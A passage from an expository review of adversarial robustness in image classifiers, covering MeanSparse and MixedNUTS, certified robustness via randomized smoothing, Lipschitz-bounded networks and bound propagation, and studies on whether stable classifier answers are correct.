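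The operation steadies the network for some values but amplifies small changes that cross its threshold. A value of 0.29 becomes 0.2, but 0.31 stays the same, so an attacker who raises a value from 0.29 to 0.31 raises the operation's output by 0.11. Gradients don't reveal this jump, because the slope is zero just below the threshold and one just above it. A convincing test should therefore include long searches that use no gradients, as well as an attack that leaves the operation out when calculating gradients.

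Amini and colleagues try a range of values for the multiple and keep the one that gives the highest robustness without much loss of clean accuracy. If they chose it using the test images, the improvement would partly reflect a good fit to those images and the attack used on them. Choosing it on separate images and then testing once would avoid this.

### MixedNUTS

MixedNUTS combines a robust classifier with a more accurate standard one, without retraining either. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, start from the observation that robust classifiers tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. The mixed classifier gives each class the probability

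(1 − w) · p_standard + w · p_robust,

where w is the weight of the robust classifier and is at least one half. Before mixing, the standard classifier's favourite class gets a probability of 1 and every other class gets 0. A formula with three adjustable numbers also changes the robust classifier's logits, to widen the gap between its confident and unconfident answers.

Suppose a combined classifier takes a weighted average of the probabilities from a standard classifier and a robust one, with a weight w of 0.6 on the robust one. On an unaltered photograph of a cat, the standard classifier assigns 100% to cat, while the robust one assigns 50% to dog and 30% to cat. The average is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58 for cat and 0.30 for dog, so the standard classifier corrects the robust one's mistake. Under attack, the standard classifier assigns 100% to truck, while the robust one assigns 85% to cat and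 5% to truck. The average is then 0.51 for cat and 0.43 for truck, so the combined classifier still labels the photograph correctly.

When the two classifiers disagree, the mixture gives the robust classifier's answer only if the robust classifier's probability for that answer exceeds its probability for the standard classifier's answer by more than (1 − w)/w, which is two thirds here. An attacker can therefore succeed by fooling the standard classifier and reducing the robust classifier's lead below that level, without changing the robust classifier's answer. An attack on the robust classifier alone would miss this weakness. Attacking the mixture directly is also difficult, because fixing the standard classifier's probabilities at 0 and 1 removes its gradient. The researchers therefore strengthened AutoAttack with attacks designed for the mixture, including a way around the missing gradient.

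The MixedNUTS paper reports that on CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS had 7.86 points higher clean accuracy than the best robust model without mixing, and 0.87 points lower robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Bunzel found that MixedNUTS came closer than any of the other 97 robust models to the clean accuracy of the best standard model, with a gap of 4.27 points.

MeanSparse's claimed benefit is extra robustness, which a stronger attack could eliminate. The main benefit of MixedNUTS is clean accuracy, which is measured without an attack, so a stronger attack couldn't reduce it. Such an attack could, however, show that the mixture loses much more than 0.87 points of robustness.

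## Certificates that prove robustness

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation up to a certain size changes a classifier's answer on a particular image. It rules out any future attack of that size, whereas the robust accuracies of MeanSparse and MixedNUTS depend on the strength of the attacks used to measure them. So far, the classifiers that researchers can certify are much less accurate than the best attack-tested ones.

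### What a certificate says

The certified radius is the distance within which the proof holds, measured in a stated norm. If a classifier labels a photograph "cat" with a certified radius of 0.5 in ℓ2, it gives the same label to every image less than 0.5 away. The decision boundary may be much further away, because the method may have failed to prove a larger radius. The proof doesn't use the true label, so it is equally valid if the photograph shows a dog.

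Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the perturbation budget, so it does use the true labels. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration Under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) extend certificates to confidence and calibration, and point out that the underlying guarantee applies to each prediction separately.

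*LiST* (2026), a paper on robust training, describes certified accuracy as a lower bound on true robust accuracy and attack-tested accuracy as an upper bound. In the earlier example of five correctly labelled images, the boundary was 2, 6, 9, 10 and 30 steps of 1/255 away, so the true robust accuracy at 8/255 was 60%. If a method can prove radii of only 1, 4, 7, 9 and 20 steps for these images, certified accuracy is 40%. If an attack misses the perturbation at 6 steps, attack-tested accuracy is 80%.

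### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a smoothed classifier from an existing one, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier adds normally distributed (Gaussian) noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and returns the base classifier's most common answer. Earlier work had proved weaker guarantees for this method. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) found the largest radius that the method can justify.

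Their argument is simplest with two classes. Suppose the base classifier answers "cat" on at least a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half. If an attacker shifts the image by a perturbation δ, the distribution of noisy copies shifts by δ too. The new distribution overlaps with the old one, which limits how far the share of "cat" answers can fall.

To find out how far, Cohen and colleagues consider every base classifier that answers "cat" on a share p of the original copies. They show that the share falls most for one with a flat boundary, perpendicular to the shift. That boundary lies σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the original image, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. After the shift, the boundary is closer by the length of δ, and the share of "cat" answers is

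Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This is more than half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p), so the certified radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the certified ℓ2 radius is 1.16. At least 91% of the answers are still "cat" after a shift of length 0.5, and at least 63% after a shift of length 1. At 1.16 the lower bound falls to 50%, so a majority for "cat" is no longer guaranteed.

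The formula gives the exact distance for a linear classifier. In the toy classifier with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the point (3, 1) is 1.6 from the boundary in ℓ2. If σ is 1, about 94.5% of noisy copies stay on the same side, so the formula gives Φ⁻¹(0.945), or about 1.6. For other classifiers the true distance may be greater, but Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius follows from the noise probabilities alone.

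An ℓ2 radius of 1.16 is small for a large photograph. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and a perturbation of this length spread evenly over them changes each by about 0.76/255, less than one brightness step. A perturbation of the same length could also move a single value through its whole range. Covering every perturbation in the usual ImageNet budget of ℓ∞ 4/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1.

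### Sampling and abstention

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the most common answer and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability. If that bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains, giving neither an answer nor a radius.

The estimate can be wrong if the random copies are unrepresentative. Cohen and colleagues set the probability of certifying a false radius to at most 0.1% per image. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, consider even this unacceptable where security is critical, and say that reducing it takes many more copies. They seem too pessimistic about the number of copies needed. When all 100,000 copies get the same answer and σ is 0.5, reducing the allowed failure probability a thousandfold, to one in a million, only lowers the certified radius from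 1.91 to 1.82.

Larger radii require many more copies. If 1,000 copies all agree, the radius is 1.23, and a hundred times as much computation raises it by just over half. In 2019, certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues therefore certified only 500 ImageNet images, which takes about 15 hours at that rate.

Classifying an image without certifying a radius is much faster. With 100 noisy copies it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also cause abstentions by moving an image to a point just inside the certified radius where two classes are almost equally common among the noisy copies. The certificate rules out a different answer there, but the classifier may abstain.

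More noise allows larger certified radii but makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, a noise level of 0.25 gave 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. A noise level of 0.5 gave 57% clean accuracy and 37% certified accuracy at a radius of 1. At a noise level of 1, clean accuracy was 44%. These figures and the certificate apply to the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier, so a user who wants the guarantee has to use the smoothed classifier's answers.

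### Lipschitz-bounded networks

A second kind of certificate uses an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant and needs no random sampling. The bound is a number K such that the network's score changes by at most K for each unit of distance the image moves. A score of s therefore can't reach zero within a distance of s/K. The toy classifier has a constant of 5 in ℓ2, so its score of 8 gives a radius of 8/5 = 1.6. With more than two classes, Hu and colleagues compare the top class with each of the others and take the smallest radius.

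It is hard to find a small enough K. *LiST* notes that calculating the exact constant is NP-hard. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a bound that is easy to compute but can be far too large. For example, ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024. If the true constant were 10, the certified radius would be about a hundred times too small.

Hu and colleagues avoid this by building LipNeXt from operations with a constant of 1. Its main layers use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. To combine information from different parts of the image, LipNeXt shifts some channels by one position and leaves the rest in place. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with the sign reversed. The activation function replaces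 some values with their absolute values, which never increases a distance. The product of the layers' constants is therefore 1 at any depth, and one run of the network is enough to calculate the radius.

The largest CIFAR-10 version of LipNeXt, trained with generated images, has 92.7% clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy is 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 55.8% at a radius of 108/255 (about 0.42). The generated images matter, as they do in adversarial training. Without them, enlarging the network from 64 million to 256 million weights raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%.

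On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion weights reaches 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255. A version trained for a radius of 1 reaches 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy. This is 8 points better than the earlier Lipschitz-bounded network in Hu and colleagues' comparison, but well below the 57% and 37% that Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 for smoothing at the same radius with a much smaller network. LipNeXt's certificates have no sampling error and take almost no computation, but the restriction on its layers seems to limit what it can learn, whereas smoothing works with any base classifier.

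### Bound propagation and certified training

Bound propagation follows the whole set of allowed images through the network. The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), starts with the lowest and highest values each pixel can take and calculates the lowest and highest values each number in the next layer could take. It repeats this layer by layer up to the logits. If the lowest possible logit of the predicted class is above the highest possible logit of every other class, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction.

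For the toy classifier at (3, 1) with an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the first input lies between 2 and 4 and the second between 0 and 2. The lowest possible score is 3·2 + 4·0 − 5 = 1, which is positive, so the answer is certified. With a budget of 1.5, the lowest score is −2.5, so there is no certificate.

These bounds are exact for a single linear score but can become very loose over several layers. For example, if two numbers inside a network both equal the same input, which lies between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. IBP treats the two numbers as independent, so it computes a range of −2 to 2. Such errors accumulate in a deep network, and the final intervals may be too wide to prove anything.

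More careful methods record how each number depends on the inputs, so that the two copies cancel. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition for programs that verify neural networks, combines these bounds with branch and bound. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases, for example by whether a ReLU's input is positive or negative, and bounds each case separately. With enough time, this search can settle the question exactly, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

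Another approach is to train a network whose bounds stay tight. Instead of the loss on perturbations that an attack finds, certified training lowers a loss calculated from the bounds, which is at least as high as the true worst-case loss. Using IBP alone makes networks easy to certify but inaccurate, so recent methods combine the two losses:

(1 − α) · L_attack + α · L_IBP,

where α determines how much the bounds count. In Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, the method AD-CERT changes the first term. It trains the network to give attacked images the same probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives the unaltered images.

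When Melis and colleagues lowered α, clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack both rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but collapsed once the bounds contributed too little to the loss. They also describe an odd finding from earlier research that training with tighter bounds than IBP's usually produces worse networks. One explanation is that the tighter bounds change abruptly as the weights change, which makes the loss harder to minimise.

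### Certified and attack-tested accuracy compared

Certified and attack-tested accuracy are comparable only when they use the same norm and budget. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 under two ℓ∞ budgets. AD-CERT and its teachers are small seven-layer convolutional networks. CNN-7, another seven-layer network with certified training, comes from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. SortNet is an earlier Lipschitz-bounded network from Melis and colleagues' comparison. MeanSparse is the record holder from Bunzel's comparison. A dash means the sources give no figure.

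| Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | AD-CERT's teacher | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 68.39% |
| 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | – |
| 8/255 | MeanSparse | 93.6% | – | 75.28% |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT's teacher | 73.55% | about 0% | 41.99% |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% |
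| 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% | – |

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the best certified accuracy is about 35 points below the best robust accuracy measured with attacks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) treats Lipschitz-based methods as the clear leaders at this budget, though AD-CERT does much better than SortNet at 2/255.

AD-CERT's results suggest that most of the gap comes from the size of the network and the amount of training data rather than from loose proofs. Its certified accuracy at 8/255 is only 0.85 points below its own accuracy under AutoAttack, so for this network the proofs leave out very few of the images that withstand the attack. Its AutoAttack accuracy is another 5.3 points below that of its teacher, which has the same architecture but didn't have to be easy to certify. The remaining 33 points separate the teacher from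 MeanSparse, a far larger network that was also trained on hundreds of millions of generated images. The true gap may be smaller, because MeanSparse's score is an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

Researchers can't simply certify the larger networks instead. Even for the seven-layer teachers, α,β-CROWN failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The "about 0%" in the table comes from those ten images and doesn't mean that the teachers aren't robust. AutoAttack failed against them on many images, but the verifier couldn't prove that a better attack would fail too.

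Better bounds can raise certified accuracy on small networks. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports certified accuracies in ℓ2 between 2% and 11.5% higher than those of an earlier method that needs a similar amount of computation. On most of these networks, adding branch and bound let the researchers certify nearly every image that had withstood PGD. The networks came from an earlier paper and have low Lipschitz constants.

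Certified training lowers AD-CERT's clean accuracy far more than its robust accuracy. At a perturbation size of 8/255, its accuracy on unaltered images is almost 20 percentage points lower than its teacher's. Training a network to keep its bounds tight can leave it with little capacity to tell classes apart. Cohen and colleagues cite an extreme case from earlier work, in which many of a network's filters and weights became exactly zero.

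Verification also takes a lot of computing time. Ladner and colleagues describe six networks with certified training, each tested on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts, and those attempts alone took almost 35 days of computing. For CNN-7 at 2/255, 6.58% of attempts timed out, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 66.04% to 72.62%. A wider version had a lower certified accuracy, 60.28%, but timed out on 14.33% of images, so it could still be the more robust of the two.

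### A certificate for one unlabelled image

Premise 2 of the argument for trust requires evidence that the classifier's answer for the user's own image is robust. Of the measures discussed so far, only a certificate can prove that no perturbation within a given radius changes the answer for an unlabelled image. If that radius is larger than the largest perturbation the user is worried about, the first two premises hold for her answer, apart from a small chance of sampling error if she uses smoothing.

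The certificate is useful even if someone has already tampered with the image. Suppose a user receives an image with a certified radius of 1.16, and an attacker could have moved it by at most 1. The original image must then lie within the certified radius, so the classifier would have given it the same answer. If the attacker had instead moved the image close to the decision boundary, the radius would be too small and the user would know that she had no guarantee.

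At 8/255, AD-CERT certifies about two thirds of the test images it classifies correctly. AutoAttack changes the answer on nearly all the rest, so for this network a missing certificate usually means the answer is fragile. For an adversarially trained network like its teacher, a missing certificate is almost no evidence either way, because the verifier fails to certify robust and fragile answers alike.

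The guarantee also applies only to the norm used in the proof, so a smoothing radius of 1.16 does not cover the usual ImageNet ℓ∞ budget. The user also has to choose the budget. One that is too small leaves out realistic attacks, while one large enough to change what the image shows makes the certificate guarantee the original label even where it is no longer correct. Bartoldson and colleagues found that a budget of 8/255 can be large enough to change what a CIFAR-10 image shows.

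Finally, a certificate assumes that the software computes exactly what the proof describes. Many proofs use exact real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every calculation, and the rounding can depend on the order in which they add numbers. Two machines running the same network may therefore give different answers for an image very close to the boundary. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) both address the difference between exact and rounded arithmetic. LipNeXt's certificates also depend on matrices that are exactly orthogonal, but its fast training method introduces small errors. Hu and colleagues correct these at the end of each pass through the data, so any remaining error should be tiny, but the proof does not account for it.

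A user who relies on a robustness certificate also trusts the program that produced it, and that program can contain mistakes. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a required counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such result and solved 3,164 problems, while another program had 955 such results. These counts may miss some false proofs, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance and reject a claim of robustness only when another program finds a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each program to output its proof, so that others can check it.

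## Whether a stable answer is a correct one

A certificate can prove that no allowed perturbation changes the classifier's answer for a user's own image. The argument for trust also needs premise 3, that a stable answer is more likely to be correct. Robustness alone doesn't make this true, because a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust but mislabels every image from any other class.

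### A classifier that always answers "cat"

A classifier that answers "cat" for every image is perfectly robust, and its certified radius is unlimited. But on a test set with equal numbers of images from ten classes, including cats, it is right only 10% of the time.

A classifier can give stable answers for every image in a test set and still be right about only 10% of them, in which case its robust accuracy is also 10%. Measuring robust accuracy would reveal the fault, but this requires labelled images. A user with one unlabelled photograph can't use a robustness certificate to judge whether this classifier's answer is correct, because its wrong answers are exactly as stable as its right ones.

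In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) use the same example to introduce a different kind of attack. Someone could edit a photograph of a cat until it showed a dog, and the classifier would still answer "cat". They call the edited photograph an invariance-based adversarial example. An ordinary attack instead changes the classifier's answer without changing the true class.

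A stable answer can be wrong for two reasons. The classifier may mislabel the original image and give the same wrong label to every image within the perturbation budget. Or the budget may be so large that it includes images of another class, and the classifier gives them all the same label. If two images within the budget of each other belong to different classes but get the same label, at least one of the labels is wrong, and a user who has only one of the images can't tell whether its label is wrong.

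### Excessive invariance

A classifier is excessively invariant if its answer stays the same when the true class changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found this in networks with standard training (*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*). They built an ImageNet network that can also run backwards to reconstruct an image from its output. The output contains as many numbers as the image. The first 1,000 are the logits, and the rest play no part in the classification.

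Jacobsen and colleagues ran a reversible classifier backwards, using the logits from one photograph and the network's remaining outputs from another. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had the logits of the first, so the network gave it the first photograph's probability for each of the 1,000 classes. The network was about as accurate as a ResNet-18, and a similar attack worked on an ordinary ResNet-152, so the reversible design doesn't explain the result. The researchers attribute it to the cross-entropy loss, which doesn't push the network to use other features once a few predict the label well.

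That experiment had no perturbation budget, but excessive invariance can also occur within one. The 2019 paper gives an example from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel brightness from 0 to 1. Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel to black or white, with the cut-off at 0.5. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so even quite large perturbations rarely change the rounded image, and the classifier is very robust in the ℓ∞ norm. If someone adds grey strokes with a brightness of 0.4 to a 1, so that people read it as a 4, rounding removes the strokes and the classifier still answers "1".

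### People and robust classifiers on altered digits

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether this happens with the best robust MNIST classifiers. Given a test digit, their program searched slightly rotated, shifted or resized training images of other classes for one close to it. The program then moved each pixel of the digit towards that image by at most the perturbation budget. It didn't use any classifier, so the altered digits were not designed to fool a particular one. The team also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

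Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new label. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the program's alterations succeeded on 21% of its 100 digits and the hand-made ones on 26%. With a budget of 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%. Everyone gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digits.

The table shows how often three classifiers agreed with people's new label on digits where the label had changed. Binary-ABS is a robust classifier that works on black-and-white versions of the digits.

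| Classifier | Budget 0.3 | Budget 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training at 0.3 | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 0% | 8% |

All three classifiers agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits. The percentages for altered digits come from few images, because most of the program's attempts failed to change which digit people saw. But the robust classifiers did much worse at both budgets. A budget of 0.4 is more than the adversarially trained network was designed for. Binary-ABS had a robust accuracy of 60% at 0.4 by the usual measure, which assumes that the original labels are still correct.

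The most striking result came from a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On all 100 digits that the program had altered within that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The certificates were sound, since they guaranteed only that the network's answers would stay the same, but it was a mistake to assume that the correct answers would too.

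These budgets are about ten times the usual one for CIFAR-10, but Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse on the altered digits than a network with standard training. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images helped, but networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than the one with standard training. A later paper, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), reported that no method yet improved robustness to this kind of attack without reducing robustness to ordinary attacks.

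### How robust training can favour the wrong feature

A network can be this insensitive to the shape of a digit and still get 99% of test digits right. Tramèr and colleagues explain this by the way people assemble datasets. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, which leaves out most of the odd cases that a person could still read. In such a dataset, a crude feature can predict the class well. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, though presumably a poor one in handwriting generally. This number is also very hard to change with a small perturbation.

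A mathematical example shows how robust training can come to prefer a feature that usually matches the class in the collected data but matches it only about half the time among all the images that people could label. A simplified version has two classes and two numbers per image. The first number defines the true class and is 0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other. The second is either 1 or −1. Its sign matches the class in, say, 95.5% of the collected images, but in only 50.5% of all the images that people could label.

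A classifier that uses the first number classifies every image correctly. But an attacker who can change a number by up to 0.99 can turn 0.5 into −0.49, so the classifier's robust accuracy, scored against the original labels, is 0%. A classifier that uses the second number is right about 95.5% of the collected images, and its robust accuracy is also 95.5% because the attacker can't turn 1 into a negative number. Robust training would produce the second classifier, which is barely better than chance on images outside the collection.

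Here the more stable answers are less reliable. The example requires a budget large enough to change the true class. With a budget of 0.4, both numbers would survive every attack, and training would favour the first because it is more accurate. So premise 3 depends partly on whether the budget is smaller than the distance between the classes.

### How large a budget can be

A simple way to choose a safe budget is to take half the distance between the two closest training images with different labels. The regions around any two differently labelled images then can't overlap. For CIFAR-10, this gives an ℓ2 budget of 1.375. Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones argue in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training* that this is too large because the method leaves out what lies between the images in the dataset.

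For each training image, they took its 3,072 nearest neighbours in each of the other classes and found the weighted average of those neighbours that was closest to the image. The smallest distance they found in CIFAR-10 was 0.578, less than half of 1.375. Most of the averages closer than 1.375 looked like strongly blurred versions of the original, with no clearly recognisable object. Training a network to keep the original label for these images amounts to training it on wrong labels.

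RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is just below this limit, but its ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can exceed it. Changing 340 values by 8/255 each already produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 0.578. Kienitz and colleagues count one value per pixel. On that count, a budget of 4/255 stays within the limit, because reaching it would take 1,360 changes and a CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels. But an attacker can change all 3,072 colour values, so a budget of 4/255 can exceed the limit too.

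A perturbation longer than 0.578 changes what an image shows only if it also points in the right direction. The 0.578 limit also comes from the worst case in the whole dataset. Only 132 of about 450,000 averages were closer than 1.375 to the original image. The limit therefore suggests that the usual budget may be too large for some images, but it doesn't estimate how many. The best evidence of how many is Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that about 7% of attacked test images no longer clearly showed their original class.

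Robust networks tend to keep their answers on these blurred images. Four of the robust networks that Kienitz and colleagues tested gave the original image and its blurred average the same label in 79% to 94% of the 132 cases, compared with 50% to 62% for the same architectures without robust training. A stable answer has little value if the image no longer shows a recognisable object.

No single limit on the size of a change can suit every image, because distances between pixel values are a poor measure of what people see. Tramèr and colleagues replace the bird in an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch with a pineapple. The change has an ℓ2 length of 19, and random noise of the same length is invisible. A classifier that keeps the goldfinch label under every change of that length must also give it to the pineapple. They also prove that finding a distance that always places images of the same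 class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

On ImageNet, the smallest ℓ∞ change they report that makes an image look like another class is 16/255, which made a cat resemble a shower curtain. This is four times the usual budget of 4/255, so collisions between classes are probably less of a problem on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. But the usual budget is so small that it leaves nearly all of the space of images unconstrained.

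### Images on which robust networks disagree

Robust training affects the decision boundary near the training images, but it does not determine where the boundary should be in regions further from them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robust ImageNet networks put their boundaries where people do. The study used two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L, all adversarially trained at ℓ∞ 4/255. Their robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%.

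To find images on which two networks disagreed, they used BigGAN, a network that generates images from a list of numbers. They assigned a different class to each network, such as "lion" to one and "race car" to the other, and searched for numbers that minimised

−log p₁(A) − log p₂(B),

where p₁(A) is the first network's probability for its assigned class A, and p₂(B) is the second network's probability for class B. The sum is close to zero only if each network is nearly certain of its own class. The search tried a group of candidates at a time and moved towards the better ones, so it didn't need gradients. BigGAN kept the results looking like objects instead of noise, though some were hard to recognise.

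The four networks form six pairs, and with eight classes there are 56 ways to assign two different classes to a pair. Each combination of pair and classes had three images, for a total of 1,008. Sixty people then classified 168 images each, so each image received ten judgements. For each image, they chose between the two classes that the networks favoured and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

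People mostly agreed with one another. An individual's choice matched the majority of the other nine people 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, depending on which network the images were made with. Each network matched individual choices about half the time on the images made with it (51.3% for ResNet-101, 50.8% for ConvNeXt-L, 49.3% for Swin-L and 48.6% for ViT-B). The networks did no better on images that all ten people classified the same way, matching 45.3% to 54.5% of choices, and they matched 48.0% to 52.6% when people said they were certain.

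The average match rate for each pair of networks is 50% by construction. The two networks always give opposite answers and the person has to choose one, so each choice matches exactly one network. The average would still be 50% if one network matched people 85% of the time and the other 15%. Within pairs, the split ranged from 42.1% to 57.9%, and none of the splits differed significantly from an even one, so no network did clearly better than the others.

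Reznik and colleagues checked that a better result was possible by simulating people whose choices followed one of the networks, with about as much disagreement among them as among the real participants. That network matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the simulated choices, even on images designed to make it disagree with another network. So if one of the four networks had boundaries like people's, it should have been apparent in the experiment.

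The search targeted each network's own weaknesses, so those results don't show how the networks would do on images made to expose the weaknesses of others. On images made with two other networks, the four matched people's choices 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Seventeen other robust models from RobustBench, which were not used to make the images, averaged 67.3%, ranging from 60.7% to 73.2%. Two people judging the same image agreed 81.3% of the time. The 50% constraint doesn't apply to these comparisons, but the RobustBench average is still 14 percentage points below the rate at which people agreed with each other.

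Among the 17 models, Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness (accuracy under attack) and agreement with human choices. With so few models, they could have missed a moderate correlation, but probably not a strong one.

The experiment also has limits. Reznik and colleagues point out that all the models were built for one threat model, that their training differed in ways the team couldn't control, and that the team had only one trained copy of each. The images were generated and selected for disagreement, so 67.3% is not an estimate of accuracy on ordinary photographs. The study had no comparison group of networks with standard training, so it can't show whether robust training moves boundaries closer to people's or further away. In an earlier experiment on simpler images, which the team cites, people tended to agree with robust networks when these disagreed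 with ordinary ones. Other work suggests that robust networks share some features with human vision.

The team doesn't report attacking the generated images, so we don't know how many of the networks' answers on them were stable. Indirect evidence suggests that many were. The networks often gave their assigned classes very high probabilities, and *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) reports that in many robust models, images with a large gap between the two highest logits tend to be further from the decision boundary. If this also holds for the generated images, pairs of robust networks gave conflicting answers that small perturbations would not have changed, and at most one answer in each pair could be correct.

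### The error that stability rules out

A defender of premise 3 can reply that stability is meant to rule out one source of error, not to guarantee correctness. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a cat, and someone then alters the photograph by less than the certified radius without changing what it shows. The classifier's label for the altered photograph must also be correct. Networks with standard training can fail on nearly every image altered this way, so the guarantee is valuable wherever attacks are likely.

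A robustness certificate can apply to a wrong answer as well as a right one. Stability makes correct answers more likely on altered images because it prevents the alterations from causing new mistakes. On an unaltered image, there are no such mistakes to prevent, so stability is useful evidence only if wrong answers tend to be less stable than right ones.

### Whether distance to the boundary predicts correctness

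Researchers can find out whether a classifier's wrong answers are less stable than its right ones by measuring the distance to the decision boundary for both sets of images. They can't determine this from robust accuracy.

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, estimated how far images were from the decision boundary in small networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a similar collection of clothing images) and CIFAR-10. They used DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear. Misclassified images were on average much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, after both standard and adversarial training. In these networks, a stable answer was therefore more likely to be correct, as premise 3 requires.

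They suggest that training causes the difference. A wrong answer on a training image produces a high loss, and training can lower it by moving the boundary towards the image and eventually past it. At any point in training, the boundary is therefore approaching many of the images still on the wrong side. This explains the result better for training images than for test images, which are not used in training. The difference may also depend on the training method. The second term of the TRADES loss rewards stability even when the answer is wrong, so it could push the boundary away from misclassified images too.

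The evidence is modest. DeepFool gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, and Mickisch and colleagues describe their paper as work in progress, with CIFAR-10 results to follow in a later version. The distances for correct and wrong answers can also overlap a lot even when their averages differ, so some wrong answers may be far from the boundary. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) describes a similar pattern in other kinds of classifier, where more robust predictions tend to be correct more often. However, that paper measures robustness to changes in the model rather than in the input.

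Even if stable answers are more often correct, a user who already has the classifier's confidence may learn little more from their stability. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) compared stability and confidence as ways of detecting errors. They measured stability by applying six mild changes to each image (rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression) and combining how often the label stayed the same with how little the confidence changed.

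Each method's score was the probability that it ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On unaltered test images, confidence scored higher than stability in every family of models. For convolutional networks whose pretrained layers stayed fixed, the difference was 0.057, and the stability check took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Among answers with high confidence, checking whether the label stayed the same was almost useless for finding errors.

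The reason is partly geometric. For a change to the image to alter the label, the network's logits have to move far enough to close the gap between the two highest. Kalita and Singh prove that

gap ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

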